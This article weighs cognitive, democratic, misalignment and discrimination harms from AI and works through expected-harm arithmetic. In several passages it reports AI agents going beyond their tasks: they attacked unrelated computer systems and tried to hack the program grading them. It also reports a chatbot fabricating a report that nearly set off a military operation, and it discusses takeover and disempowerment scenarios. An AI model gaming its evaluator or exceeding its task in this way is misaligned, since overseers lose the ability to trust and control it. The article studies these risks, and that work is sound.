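# Are AI's most immediate harms cognitive and democratic? The dispute over which AI risks should come first

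## What the dispute is about and who takes part

Researchers, company leaders, journalists and policy writers disagree about which harms from artificial intelligence (AI) societies should deal with first. These harms are hard to compare. AI systems have already refused loans to identifiable people. If a generation gets worse at understanding arguments, the harm builds up slowly and has no obvious victim. No AI has escaped human control and killed people on a large scale, but that would be far worse than the other two harms.

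Three views dominate the argument. The capacity-first view is that damage to human thinking and democratic self-rule should be dealt with first. For example, people who let chatbots reason for them for years may lose the ability to notice when an official reasons badly. The misalignment-first view is that priority should go to AI systems that act against human intentions, possibly with catastrophic results. An example of such behavior is a system that is supposed to pass a test and instead hacks the computer marking it. The discrimination-first view is that unequal and unjust treatment by systems already in use should come first, as when a hiring program marks women down because past employers did. Few people who hold these views use the labels, and many hold parts of two. "First" can also mean soonest, gravest or most neglected, and writers rarely say which they mean.

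### The capacity-first view

This view rests on several ideas that are easy to confuse, and driving can illustrate the differences. Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task to an outside tool, as a driver does when she lets satellite navigation choose the route. Cognitive surrender is adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no checking, as when the driver follows the navigation despite a sign saying the road is closed. Deskilling is losing an ability one had, as when the driver no longer knows the way to work after five years of using navigation. Failure to learn is never gaining the ability, as with her son, who learned to drive with the navigation always on and never knew the way. Detecting either problem requires measuring unaided performance, meaning how well each of them finds the way with the navigation off. A single test cannot distinguish deskilling from failure to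 learn, so a researcher also needs to know how well the mother could find the way before.

The democratic half of the view also uses the term contestability, which means that a person affected by a decision can learn the grounds for it and challenge it before someone accountable. When a computer program takes away a family's housing benefit, the family has this protection if a named official must explain the decision and can reverse it.

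*Don’t Tread on Me* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, links AI's cognitive and democratic harms most explicitly. It starts from the premise that democratic institutions answer to the people, who enforce this by questioning authority. In its account, AI makes officials' decisions harder to question and citizens less able to question them. Officials rely on systems whose logic is hard to trace because a company owns the code, the system works by complex pattern recognition, or both. The examples include COMPAS, a program that forecasts re-offending for some US courts, and a Florida scheme in which police visited the homes of residents whom software had flagged as likely criminals. Meanwhile, citizens get used to offloading their thinking to AI and lose the skills they would need to question such decisions. The paper therefore presents AI as "a force that simultaneously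 erodes human cognition and democratic accountability".

From this the Stimson Center derives two conditions that AI must meet to be democratically legitimate. Decisions made with AI must stay under identifiable human authority and be transparent enough to contest, and schools must teach Americans to use AI "without surrendering their own judgment". Three proposals for federal law follow:

1. Congress would amend education statutes to define AI fluency and cognitive surrender, and tie federal funding to teaching the one without the other.
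2. It would amend administrative law to define life-altering decisions made by AI, and require an identifiable human to review each one and to document the reasons for approving or rejecting it.
3. Federal agencies would have to publish inventories of the AI they use in decision-making, with the decision criteria, the known limitations and the routes of appeal.

Only the first of these concerns how people think. The other two would be worth having even if AI had no effect on thinking, and a campaigner against discrimination could support both. The Stimson Center also concedes that research on AI and cognition "remains limited" and that similar fears about calculators proved unfounded, though it argues that calculators never replaced judgment. The larger gap is in the link between the cognitive and democratic harms, which is central to the argument but so far a plausible conjecture. The center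 describes opaque government and cites studies of students' and workers' thinking, but none of the research it cites measures whether heavy users of AI become worse at holding officials to account.

The Stimson Center says the paper "reframes the debate along a new axis", beside the familiar ones of national security, jobs, safety and civil liberties. The paper does not rank the loss of human judgment above the danger of rogue machines, and it even draws on the rival view. On its account, the "strongest incentive to act" is that nobody can build a reliable "kill switch" to shut down errant AI, and it cites research from the AI company Anthropic and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. This worry about misalignment supports the case for protecting human judgment, because if machines may soon be hard to switch off, people should keep the ability and the legal standing to oversee them.

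*AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender* (Liu, 2026) ranks the risks much more bluntly. Evan Liu, who had recently graduated from Harvard in applied mathematics and economics, also proposes a mechanism that the think tank lacks. He describes learning as a wager that the future will reward years of slow effort. He argues that AI worsens the odds by making competent work easy to produce, and that it takes away the identity that mastery used to confer, so young people stop placing the bet. He is concerned more with people failing to learn skills than with losing them, and more with motivation than with habit. His evidence is what he saw among classmates, together with surveys showing that his generation doubts its financial prospects for reasons that, as he says, have nothing to do with AI.

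Liu's essay, though, ranks the risks almost entirely in its title. The closest the body comes is the line that "AI threatens humanity with temptation" rather than with brutality. Liu gives no reason to think that rogue machines are unlikely or would do little harm, and he doesn't discuss discrimination. He doesn't discuss democracy either, so the essay supports only the cognitive half of the capacity-first view.

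The philosopher Nir Eisikovits had come closer to ranking all three harms in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023). He called fears of catastrophe "overblown and misdirected". Deepfakes and biased decisions about loans and hiring were, in his view, "big problems" that deserved policymakers' attention, but they had "been around for a while" and were "hardly cataclysmic". The danger he took most seriously was "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". He argued that people who let algorithms make their daily judgments will gradually get worse at making them, and that if chatbots make writing assignments unworkable, teachers will lose a main tool for teaching critical thinking.

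Eisikovits ranked lost skills above catastrophe because he thought catastrophe very improbable, not because he thought lost skills were worse than extinction. He granted that the species "will survive such losses", though it would end up impoverished. His reason for thinking catastrophe improbable was the state of the technology in 2023. AI was "simply nowhere near gaining the ability" to cause a catastrophe, he wrote, because it executed narrow tasks, could not plan towards goals of its own and had no independent access to critical systems. That premise no longer holds, since by the summer of 2026 groups of AI agents were carrying out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. His worry about judgment may be as sound as it was then, but someone who wants to keep it at the top of the list now needs a different argument for ranking catastrophe below it.

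In *Brainrot* (2026), Ilias Chalkidis and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen argue that cognitive and mental health risks "are rarely addressed, if at all" in work on AI safety and alignment. They searched company documents and the proceedings of leading AI conferences for keywords belonging to different kinds of risk. They found cognitive and mental health threats in 10 of about 18,000 conference papers from 2025. Two of those papers concerned addiction to AI, and none concerned deskilling. Discrimination and hate speech, by contrast, had been a leading concern of developers from the start. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that regulation, commercial interest and ease of measurement explain the gap, since toxic output from a model is easier to detect than a decline in a user's memory.

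A neglected harm may still be small, and Chalkidis and Søgaard do not estimate its size relative to the others. They also did not count work on misalignment. Loss of control is in the broader taxonomy of AI risks they start from but not among the areas they compare, so their figures cannot show that companies put preventing it ahead of protecting people's thinking. The figures do complicate the discrimination-first view, whose supporters also complain that discrimination is neglected. However, the search recorded only whether a company mentioned or tested for a problem, not whether anyone solved it.

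### The misalignment-first view

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers or users did not intend. Eisikovits's essay in Scientific American retells a thought experiment in which an AI told to get a table at a popular restaurant shuts down phone networks and traffic lights to keep other diners away. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Misalignment and existential risk overlap only in part, because most misaligned behaviour does minor harm, such as wasting someone's afternoon, and a perfectly obedient AI could help a terrorist design a plague.

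Much of the argument for this view rests on expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1 percent chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as ten deaths. When the possible loss is everyone alive, the expected harm is enormous even if the probability is small.

The best-known text on this side is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation. It declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", alongside threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's founding figures. The statement does not compare extinction with AI's other harms, and it leaves open whether the cause would be a misaligned system or a malicious person. It therefore commits its signatories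 to less than the misalignment-first view, though people often treat it as that view's manifesto.

The warnings of September 2026 were more specific. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported replies from two of his former colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a related team, wrote that concern was greater among more senior employees.

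Coxon also wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger". This is the closest any of the three came to a ranking, but it compares AI with other human activities, not one AI harm with another. These statements are testimony from people who see models that the public does not. That is a reason to listen, but they published no calculation behind the 10 percent, and VandeHei and Allen called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". The warnings are also about future danger. Hubinger described the risk from current models as "low", according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). He and Coxon want societies to act before the harm arrives, because afterwards may be too late.

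Company leaders followed within days. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on Saturday 12 September. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had changed his mind. The first was that since roughly that summer AI had been speeding up the construction of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

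The damage from that incident was minimal, as Amodei acknowledges. But he fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm that behaved just as badly but had more skill could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This prediction assumes that developers won't get better at alignment as fast as they get better at building models. Amodei argues for slowing down because at present they are not sure to, and an extra year or two could be well spent. He argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, whereas today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

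His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would get lasting, employee-like access to each leading laboratory. Anthropic promised to grant this access regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on what developers and the societies that govern them choose to do.

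Amodei names three risks at the start of his September essay: loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He does not list discrimination or weakened thinking, and he does not argue that they matter less. His view on democracy is nearly the opposite of the capacity-first writers' view, since he believes AI could bring "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". But he wants slower progress partly so that the public has time to deliberate on how to use the technology, which the Stimson Center could also want. The two sides' views are even closer on gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, such as when a ministry hands one more kind of decision to software every year.

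### The discrimination-first view

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system treats some groups of people worse than others or produces worse results for them. A standard example is a lending program that learned from decades of biased decisions and so turns down more applicants from Black neighbourhoods. Concern about this harm doesn't depend on forecasts. Eisikovits took the age of the problem as a reason for calm, but people on this side can take it as a sign of how long those harmed have waited for a remedy.

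Timnit Gebru is among the best-known researchers who hold the view. She once co-led Google's ethical AI team and now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute. Google fired her in 2020, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), for writing a paper about the costs of large language models and their tendency to promote racism. In that August interview, she traced the problem to the data. She said the internet, from which the models learn, "represents hegemonic views", and even Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male". A system trained on such material reproduces the existing order in the decisions people use it for.

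She replied to the September warnings in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She argued that the companies should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" but instead market them as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". "What is actually happening is regulatory capture", she said, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own ends. In her account, the companies lobby to police themselves and so avoid liability under existing laws. The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026), a Chinese news site, headlined its own interview with her with a warning, in translation, against letting "models out of control" become an excuse that frees companies from liability.

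That second point is a strong one. If a company's agents break into someone else's computers, talk of a runaway machine can draw attention away from the firm that built and launched them. But that is little evidence about whether the danger exists. Companies can profit from true warnings as well as false ones, and Coxon, who insisted that his was "not a marketing stunt", gave it while leaving the industry. The contrast between faulty and powerful systems is also less secure than it was, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident did what nobody wanted and were competent enough for it to matter.

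In her October reply, which is about accountability, Gebru also says less about discrimination than one might expect. She prioritizes unequal treatment in her August interview and earlier work, but she does not weigh that harm against the weakening of people's thinking in either interview. She is arguing against people who forecast extinction, so readers have to infer where she would place the capacity-first view.

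### Other harms in the present

Critics of the September warnings often use "present harms" or "existing harms" to cover different concerns. Natasha Lennard (2026), writing for The Intercept in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Her wording sounds much like Gebru's, but she was concerned mainly with data centers and war machines. She set aside what the executives sincerely believe and pointed to their timing, as they spoke up just when opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was spreading across party lines.

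Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, has different priorities. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", he said in Mills (2026), *Wharton's Mollick*, before complaining that existential risk was "stealing all the attention". He wants some of that attention to go to jobs, and to policies that encourage employers to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them. He also thinks AI is damaging schools but might become a universal tutor, so he sees a choice still open in education, a central concern of the capacity-first view. His complaint is about how people divide their attention, and he could be right about that even if extinction is the worst thing AI could do.

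In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic criticises AI over war, health care and students' cognitive surrender. His most striking case, taken from CNN, would be hard to assign to any one of the three views. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to prepare a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely reported that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces mobilised to board the ship, and military planes had already taken off when officials examined the report and called the operation off. The chatbot was not pursuing an aim of its own. The immediate failure was an unchecked answer, which is what capacity-first writers warn about, but it could have led to a clash between two nuclear powers.

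## Arguments for putting one harm before another

### Four meanings of "immediate"

Someone who calls an AI harm "immediate" may mean that it is already happening, that it is likely to happen soonest, that people must act now because the chance to prevent it will pass, or that AI causes it directly. People arguing about priority often switch between these meanings, and each meaning can put a different harm first.

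If "immediate" means "already happening", discrimination has the best claim to be the most immediate harm, because lending programs have turned down real applicants. The other two harms have also begun, since students hand their essays to chatbots and AI agents have attacked computers that nobody told them to attack, but it is less clear how much damage these have done.

"Likely to happen soonest" refers to large-scale damage that has yet to arrive. A general decline in thinking is a good candidate. Students who started a four-year high school in autumn 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, graduated in 2026, so any effect on their schooling has had time to build up. But anyone who shares Amodei's fear of an internet takeover within six to twelve months would put misalignment first by this criterion.

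A harm can also be immediate in the sense that it needs action now, even if the harm itself is far off. A town has to build its flood wall before the flood, whether the flood comes next spring or in twenty years. This sense of "immediate" supports the misalignment-first view most, because people may not get a second chance to correct an AI system that can stop them from switching it off.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes two scholars who were addressing different questions. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni challenged the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being near. Etzioni was discussing when the danger would come, while Bostrom was discussing how important it was to prepare.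 Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that "near-term" and "long-term" combine four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are and how extreme. People who sort the field into two camps can therefore miss combinations, such as a simple system in use today whose effects last for generations.

If "immediate" means that AI causes the harm directly, the clearest cases are small acts of misalignment such as the attacks in the Hugging Face incident, which no person chose. Other harms depend more on human choices. A biased lending program copies people's past decisions, and a bank decides to use it. People's thinking weakens through their own habits, and democracy suffers only if they then fail to challenge officials. Directness matters for deciding who should answer for a harm, but has little to do with its severity.

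### Expected harm and a worked example

Expected harm is harder to calculate when a harm is spread over many years. The usual method is to add up the years and shrink the later ones:

expected harm = p₁H₁/(1 + r) + p₂H₂/(1 + r)² + p₃H₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here p₁ is the probability that the harm occurs one year from now, H₁ is its size, and r is the discount rate, which sets how much less a harm counts for each year of delay. At 3 percent, 100 deaths in thirty years count as about 41 deaths today. Some people discount because they care less about the distant future. Others think this is indefensible, since a child's death in 2056 is as bad as one today, but they still discount a little because somebody may find a remedy before the harm occurs.

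The largest harm is not always the best one to work on. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that advises people on choosing careers that do good, ranks problems by three quantities. Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem. Tractability, which the framework calls solvability, is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. Neglectedness depends on how few resources it gets already. Put together, they estimate what an extra dollar achieves:

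good done per extra dollar ≈ scale × share solved by doubling spending ÷ current spending

The division is there because doubling a large budget costs more than doubling a small one. 80,000 Hours also warns that a narrow, well-chosen problem will look better than a broad one, as malaria does compared with global health. A comparison of "students' loss of writing skills" with "AI misalignment" may show this effect.

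The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI weakens people's thinking, and each year this does as much harm as if everyone alive lost about a day of healthy life, or some 20 million years in total. This harm is certain and lasts thirty years, until schools and workplaces adapt. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that, thirty years from now, a misaligned AI kills 2.5 billion people who would each have lived another forty years. They would lose 100 billion years of life, so the expected harm before discounting is 1 billion years. The table gives the totals in millions of years of healthy life.

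| Assumptions | Loss of ability | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No discount, loss lasts 30 years | 600 | 1,000 |
| 3 percent discount, loss lasts 30 years | 392 | 412 |
| 5 percent discount, loss lasts 30 years | 307 | 231 |
| 3 percent discount, loss lasts 10 years | 171 | 412 |
| 3 percent discount, loss never ends | 667 | 412 |

The ranking of the two harms reverses at a discount rate of about 3.3 percent. A higher rate reduces the weight of the disaster more, because all of its harm falls in the thirtieth year, while the loss of ability starts at once. The ranking depends just as much on how long the loss of ability lasts. At a 3 percent rate, it comes first if it lasts 33 years or more. Without discounting, a loss that never ends adds up without limit. The same could be true of an extinction that prevented endless future generations, in which case the formula can't rank the two.

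Tractability can reverse the order again. Suppose the world spends $1 billion on each problem, and doubling the money would prevent 5 percent of the loss of ability but only 1 percent of the disaster risk. Without discounting, the disaster is the greater harm, but the extra billion would save the equivalent of 30 million years of life if spent on preventing the loss of ability and only 10 million if spent on preventing the disaster. If it could cut the disaster risk by 10 percent, it would save 100 million years when spent on the disaster, which would then be the better use of the money.

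The result in this example depends most on the probability of the disaster. If that were 10 percent instead of 1, the disaster would come first at any discount rate below 15 percent, provided the loss of ability lasted thirty years. Disputes about whether advanced AI would seek power therefore have wide consequences. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) connects them to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about that risk strengthen the case for working on AI's present harms, poverty and climate change. 80,000 Hours judges scale mainly by what matters to future generations, though it invites readers with other values to substitute their own measure.

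The least certain number is how many days of healthy life the ability to follow an argument is worth. Nobody knows, and a person who values self-government highly might say thirty. That value alone would rank the loss of this ability far ahead, even if no forecast changed.

### Thinking as the means to deal with everything else

A capacity-first writer could fairly object that the example treats the two harms as separate. Dealing with any harm from AI takes citizens who can follow an argument, notice a bad decision and vote someone out. If they lose those abilities, they will handle every other problem worse.

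Suppose weaker thinking also leads to weaker oversight of AI companies, which raises the chance of the disaster from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. At a 3 percent discount rate, the extra half a percentage point adds an expected loss of 206 million years of life. With the 392 million from the loss of ability itself, the total is 598 million, well above the 412 million from the original disaster risk, so the calculation now favors the capacity-first view.

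However, about a third of its new total consists of deaths in the disaster. That third would vanish if the disaster were impossible and double if it were twice as deadly. The argument's extra weight thus depends on the harm it is supposed to outrank. A writer who thinks, as Eisikovits did, that fears of catastrophe are overblown cannot also use them to raise the importance of thinking. Comparing the two totals also risks double counting, because the same 206 million appears in both this total and the full disaster risk, which is now 618 million.

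The argument is stronger as a reason for choosing a remedy. Suppose, as before, that doubling the spending on thinking repairs 5 percent of the damage, and doubling the spending on alignment removes 1 percent of the risk. The spending on thinking would then save about 10 million years of life by making the disaster less likely, and the spending on alignment would save about 6 million. On these numbers, even someone who cared only about the disaster should fund better thinking over alignment.

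The argument depends on that half a percentage point, and the true figure might be small because only a limited number of engineers, outside evaluators and officials check whether advanced models are safe. Their skill may matter more than the average citizen's, though the average citizen still matters because those officials answer to voters. Supporters of the other views can also make the same kind of argument. A family that has lost its home because of a biased program has less time and money to hold anyone to account, and people who have died in a disaster can't hold anyone to account.

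### The claims of people whom AI has wronged

Supporters of the discrimination-first view can reject adding up harms and benefits across people. A woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of the neighbourhood she lives in has a complaint against the bank. Telling her that the same program saved a million other customers a minute each, almost two years in total, would not answer her complaint, because it is about how the bank treated her.

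Having an identifiable victim is only a weak reason to put a harm first, though it is part of this argument's appeal. The people who would die in a disaster are just as real, even if nobody can name them yet. For example, a mine owner who saves money on roof supports wrongs whichever miners the roof later falls on.

Injustice is a better reason to put one harm before another. The bank has a duty to stop treating applicants unfairly, and doing good elsewhere does not remove that duty. But the duty falls on the bank and its regulators, so it does not settle whether a charity with $10 million should spend it on fair lending or on alignment. If Coxon is right, AI companies are also wronging people, by exposing everyone to a risk of death that most never agreed to. This argument supports the capacity-first view least, because when people stop thinking for themselves, often nobody else is to blame.

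*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a split between safety researchers, who treat alignment as a problem of control, and ethics researchers, who treat it as one of justice. It also sets out the "distraction argument" that focusing on improbable catastrophes diverts talent, money and attention from harms that already fall mostly on marginalized communities. People often make this argument in the name of justice, but much of it concerns consequences, because it depends on whether the diversion really happens and what the diverted resources would have achieved. The paper also presents an opposing doubt about how tractable ethics researchers' recommendations are.

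The way researchers define harm can also hide victims before anyone ranks the harms. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which examines how AI safety research deals with harms to Black people, covers 2,182 safety papers, none of which names Black communities. The abstracts describe what a model does, such as giving a forbidden answer, rather than whom it hurts. Only 28 of the papers, or 1.3 percent, deal with catastrophic risk, so papers about catastrophe are not crowding out Black people's injuries. Researchers do document such injuries in health care, hiring and speech recognition, but they mainly classify them as bias and publish the work as ethics research.

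### Losses that cannot be undone

Another argument is that irreversible harms should come first. A legislature can repeal a bad law and a bank can compensate a customer, but nobody can reverse human extinction. On this argument, extinction takes priority over any harm that leaves survivors to repair it.

Permanence alone does not justify putting a harm first, since the loss of a family recipe can be permanent too. The worked example also already includes permanence. At a 3 percent discount rate, a loss of ability that never ends counts as 667 million years, and one that ends after ten years counts as 171 million. Giving permanent harms extra weight beyond that requires another reason. A decent one is that people who can still change course can also correct their mistakes about which harm is worst.

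Some harms from discrimination cannot be reversed. A man who spends three extra years in prison because a program overestimated his risk of re-offending does not get those years back. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise the possibility that injustices from today's algorithms could have "very long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality in society".

Whether people recover the ability to think probably depends on how they lost it. A lawyer who once wrote good arguments but has let a chatbot write them for five years can practise, and she remembers what a good argument looks like. Someone who never learned has a harder task, because he may not notice what he lacks, and he has less time to learn at thirty than he had at fifteen. For a whole society to recover, it also needs enough teachers who still have the ability. These are conjectures, but how long the loss lasts would decide the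 ranking in the example. The loss ranks far behind the disaster if schools repair it in ten years, and ahead of it if the loss lasts more than thirty-three.

Institutions have recovered from very bad states. Spain, for example, held free elections in 1977 after almost four decades of dictatorship. But institutions can also get stuck. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses lock-in, in which a choice becomes hard to reverse once people have built around it. Its examples include the width of railway tracks, which Britain settled by an act of Parliament in 1846 and the United States settled largely through the outcome of its civil war. A state that has rebuilt its tax offices and courts around AI might find it just as hard to go back. Another reason to doubt that past recoveries are a good guide is that every past government, however brutal, needed people to run it.

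### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and they also depend on people to function. Pay for labor has made up about 60 percent of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. A state funded by taxes needs productive citizens, and even a dictator needs soldiers who are willing to obey.

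If AI does the work, both reasons weaken. People with no wages have less to spend and cannot usefully strike, and an army of machines does not refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes, as an example of governments becoming less responsive when they need their people less. Nobody has to plan the change, because a company that keeps humans in charge of every decision loses business to a faster rival that does not, and countries face the same pressure from one another.

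Kulveit and colleagues argue that when the state tries to correct the economy, or voters try to correct the state, the correction can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could tax AI companies' profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depended on them for its revenue. People might stay rich but lose influence, which they call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land or energy because AI systems had outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of influence as "effectively irreversible", since the strikes, votes and protests that might reverse it would no longer work.

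Gradual disempowerment resembles the capacity-first view, but in this story citizens could reason as well as ever and still lose their leverage, because nobody would need their labor or consent. Lessons in critical thinking would not restore it. The two views are closest on what the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and companies stop developing skills that they expect machines to take over. Liu similarly describes young people who no longer bet on mastery. Gradual disempowerment also differs from the usual story about misalignment, since each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked.

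The proposed remedies start with measuring things such as AI's share of the economy and how complex laws have become. Governments could then require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenues and develop faster and more representative democratic processes. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopted them when others did not would fall behind. They emphasise that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

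*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If machines do all the work, their human owners receive the income, and governments could tax anything the AI systems themselves earned. If alignment works, truthful AI advisers would warn the few dozen heads of state and company bosses that they were losing control, and so few people should be able to agree to stop. The notes consider it more likely that a small group would end up with nearly all the power. They estimate that the disempowerment of all humans despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

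This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a separate existential risk. It is a much weaker objection to worrying about democracy, because a citizen who has lost all influence to a dozen billionaires is hardly better off politically than one who has lost it to software.

The notes also bear on which harm needs action now. People might notice a sudden takeover only when it was too late to resist, whereas a slow decline would give them years to study it and respond with AI's help. On that reasoning, work on the slow decline can wait. This assumes that people will keep the means to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose those means.

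Another reply accepts the forecast but questions whether the outcome is bad. When Kulveit (2025) posted *Gradual Disempowerment* on an online forum, Matthew Barnett asked in a comment whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial ethical standpoint. He compared it with the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the aristocrats lost power to other humans, whose lives improved. It works for AI only if the systems that gain power have interests that matter morally, or if they use their power well.

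### Accumulative existential risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also denies that people must choose between social harms and catastrophe. Most writing on existential risk from AI assumes what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys humanity or ruins its prospects. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions could weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

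Her illustration is set in 2040, when fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have left people unable to agree on what is true. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments cannot organise a joint response because people trust neither their governments nor each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The collapse in this scenario is visible, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think prosperity could hide people's loss of influence.

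A simple way to express the idea is to split the chance of collapse in two:

chance of collapse = chance of a severe shock × chance that society fails to recover from it

With invented numbers again, a 10 percent chance of the shock and a 10 percent chance of failing to recover give a 1 percent chance of collapse. If distrust and weakened institutions raise the chance of failing to recover to 15 percent, the chance of collapse rises to 1.5 percent, the same half-point increase that weaker oversight caused in the worked example. Kasirzadeh offers a mechanism for the claim that damage to thinking and trust makes catastrophe more likely. The argument has the same limitation, since most of the importance it gives to this damage still comes from the collapse.

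This should trouble supporters of the discrimination-first view too. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social harm has existential implications, and her scenario covers only those that could damage whole systems. A hiring program that rejects women for thirty years might never bring civilisation closer to collapse. If people valued preventing social harms only because it helps prevent collapse, they would give that program a lower priority, however unjust it was.

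She considers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is evidence that trouble spreads fast, but most of the affected systems recovered, so it is not evidence that recovery is impossible. The second objection is that the interactions are too complex to predict. She replies that the world really is complex, and that monitoring could give early warnings. That is a fair defence of studying the risk, but it gives her no probability to use in ranking it. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, alongside a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find.

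Jedlička objects that both accounts leave out how people would respond. Societies in them slide towards disaster almost without resistance. He expects conflict, and cites the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 and the creative-industry unions that have gone on strike for protection from AI. Trends may also vary between countries, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. They may branch or reverse, so the gradual route to a single global outcome is unlikely.

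He is right that resistance deserves more attention, but he somewhat overstates his case in claiming that the feedback in both accounts always makes things worse. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest at some length, though only to argue that AI surveillance could suppress it. His examples also only partly support him. The machine-breakers fought hard, but he acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance could also do harm, since a violent revolt against AI could be the shock that a weakened society fails to survive.

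### Disagreements about facts and about values

If people rank harms differently because they expect different things to happen, evidence could bring them together. It would help less if they want different things. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released December 2025, since revised) tried to find out which it is. The study covered 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show popular with AI researchers. Several AI models broke the guests' statements about AI risk into chains of reasoning and filled in unspoken steps. They labelled each step as a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment. The study then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the points where their chains contradicted each other.

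On existential risk, 40 percent of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about present facts and only 11 percent about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. On jobs, forecasts made up 48 percent of the root disagreements and values 7 percent.

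The debate over AI companions showed a different pattern. Disagreements over cause and effect were still the most common, but about a third of the disagreements concerned values. Eugenia Kuyda, who builds AI companions, offers evidence that they make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute this evidence, but he doubts that relief from an artificial partner is as good as relief from a human one. The sample for this debate was small, and the higher share of value disagreements was not statistically significant.

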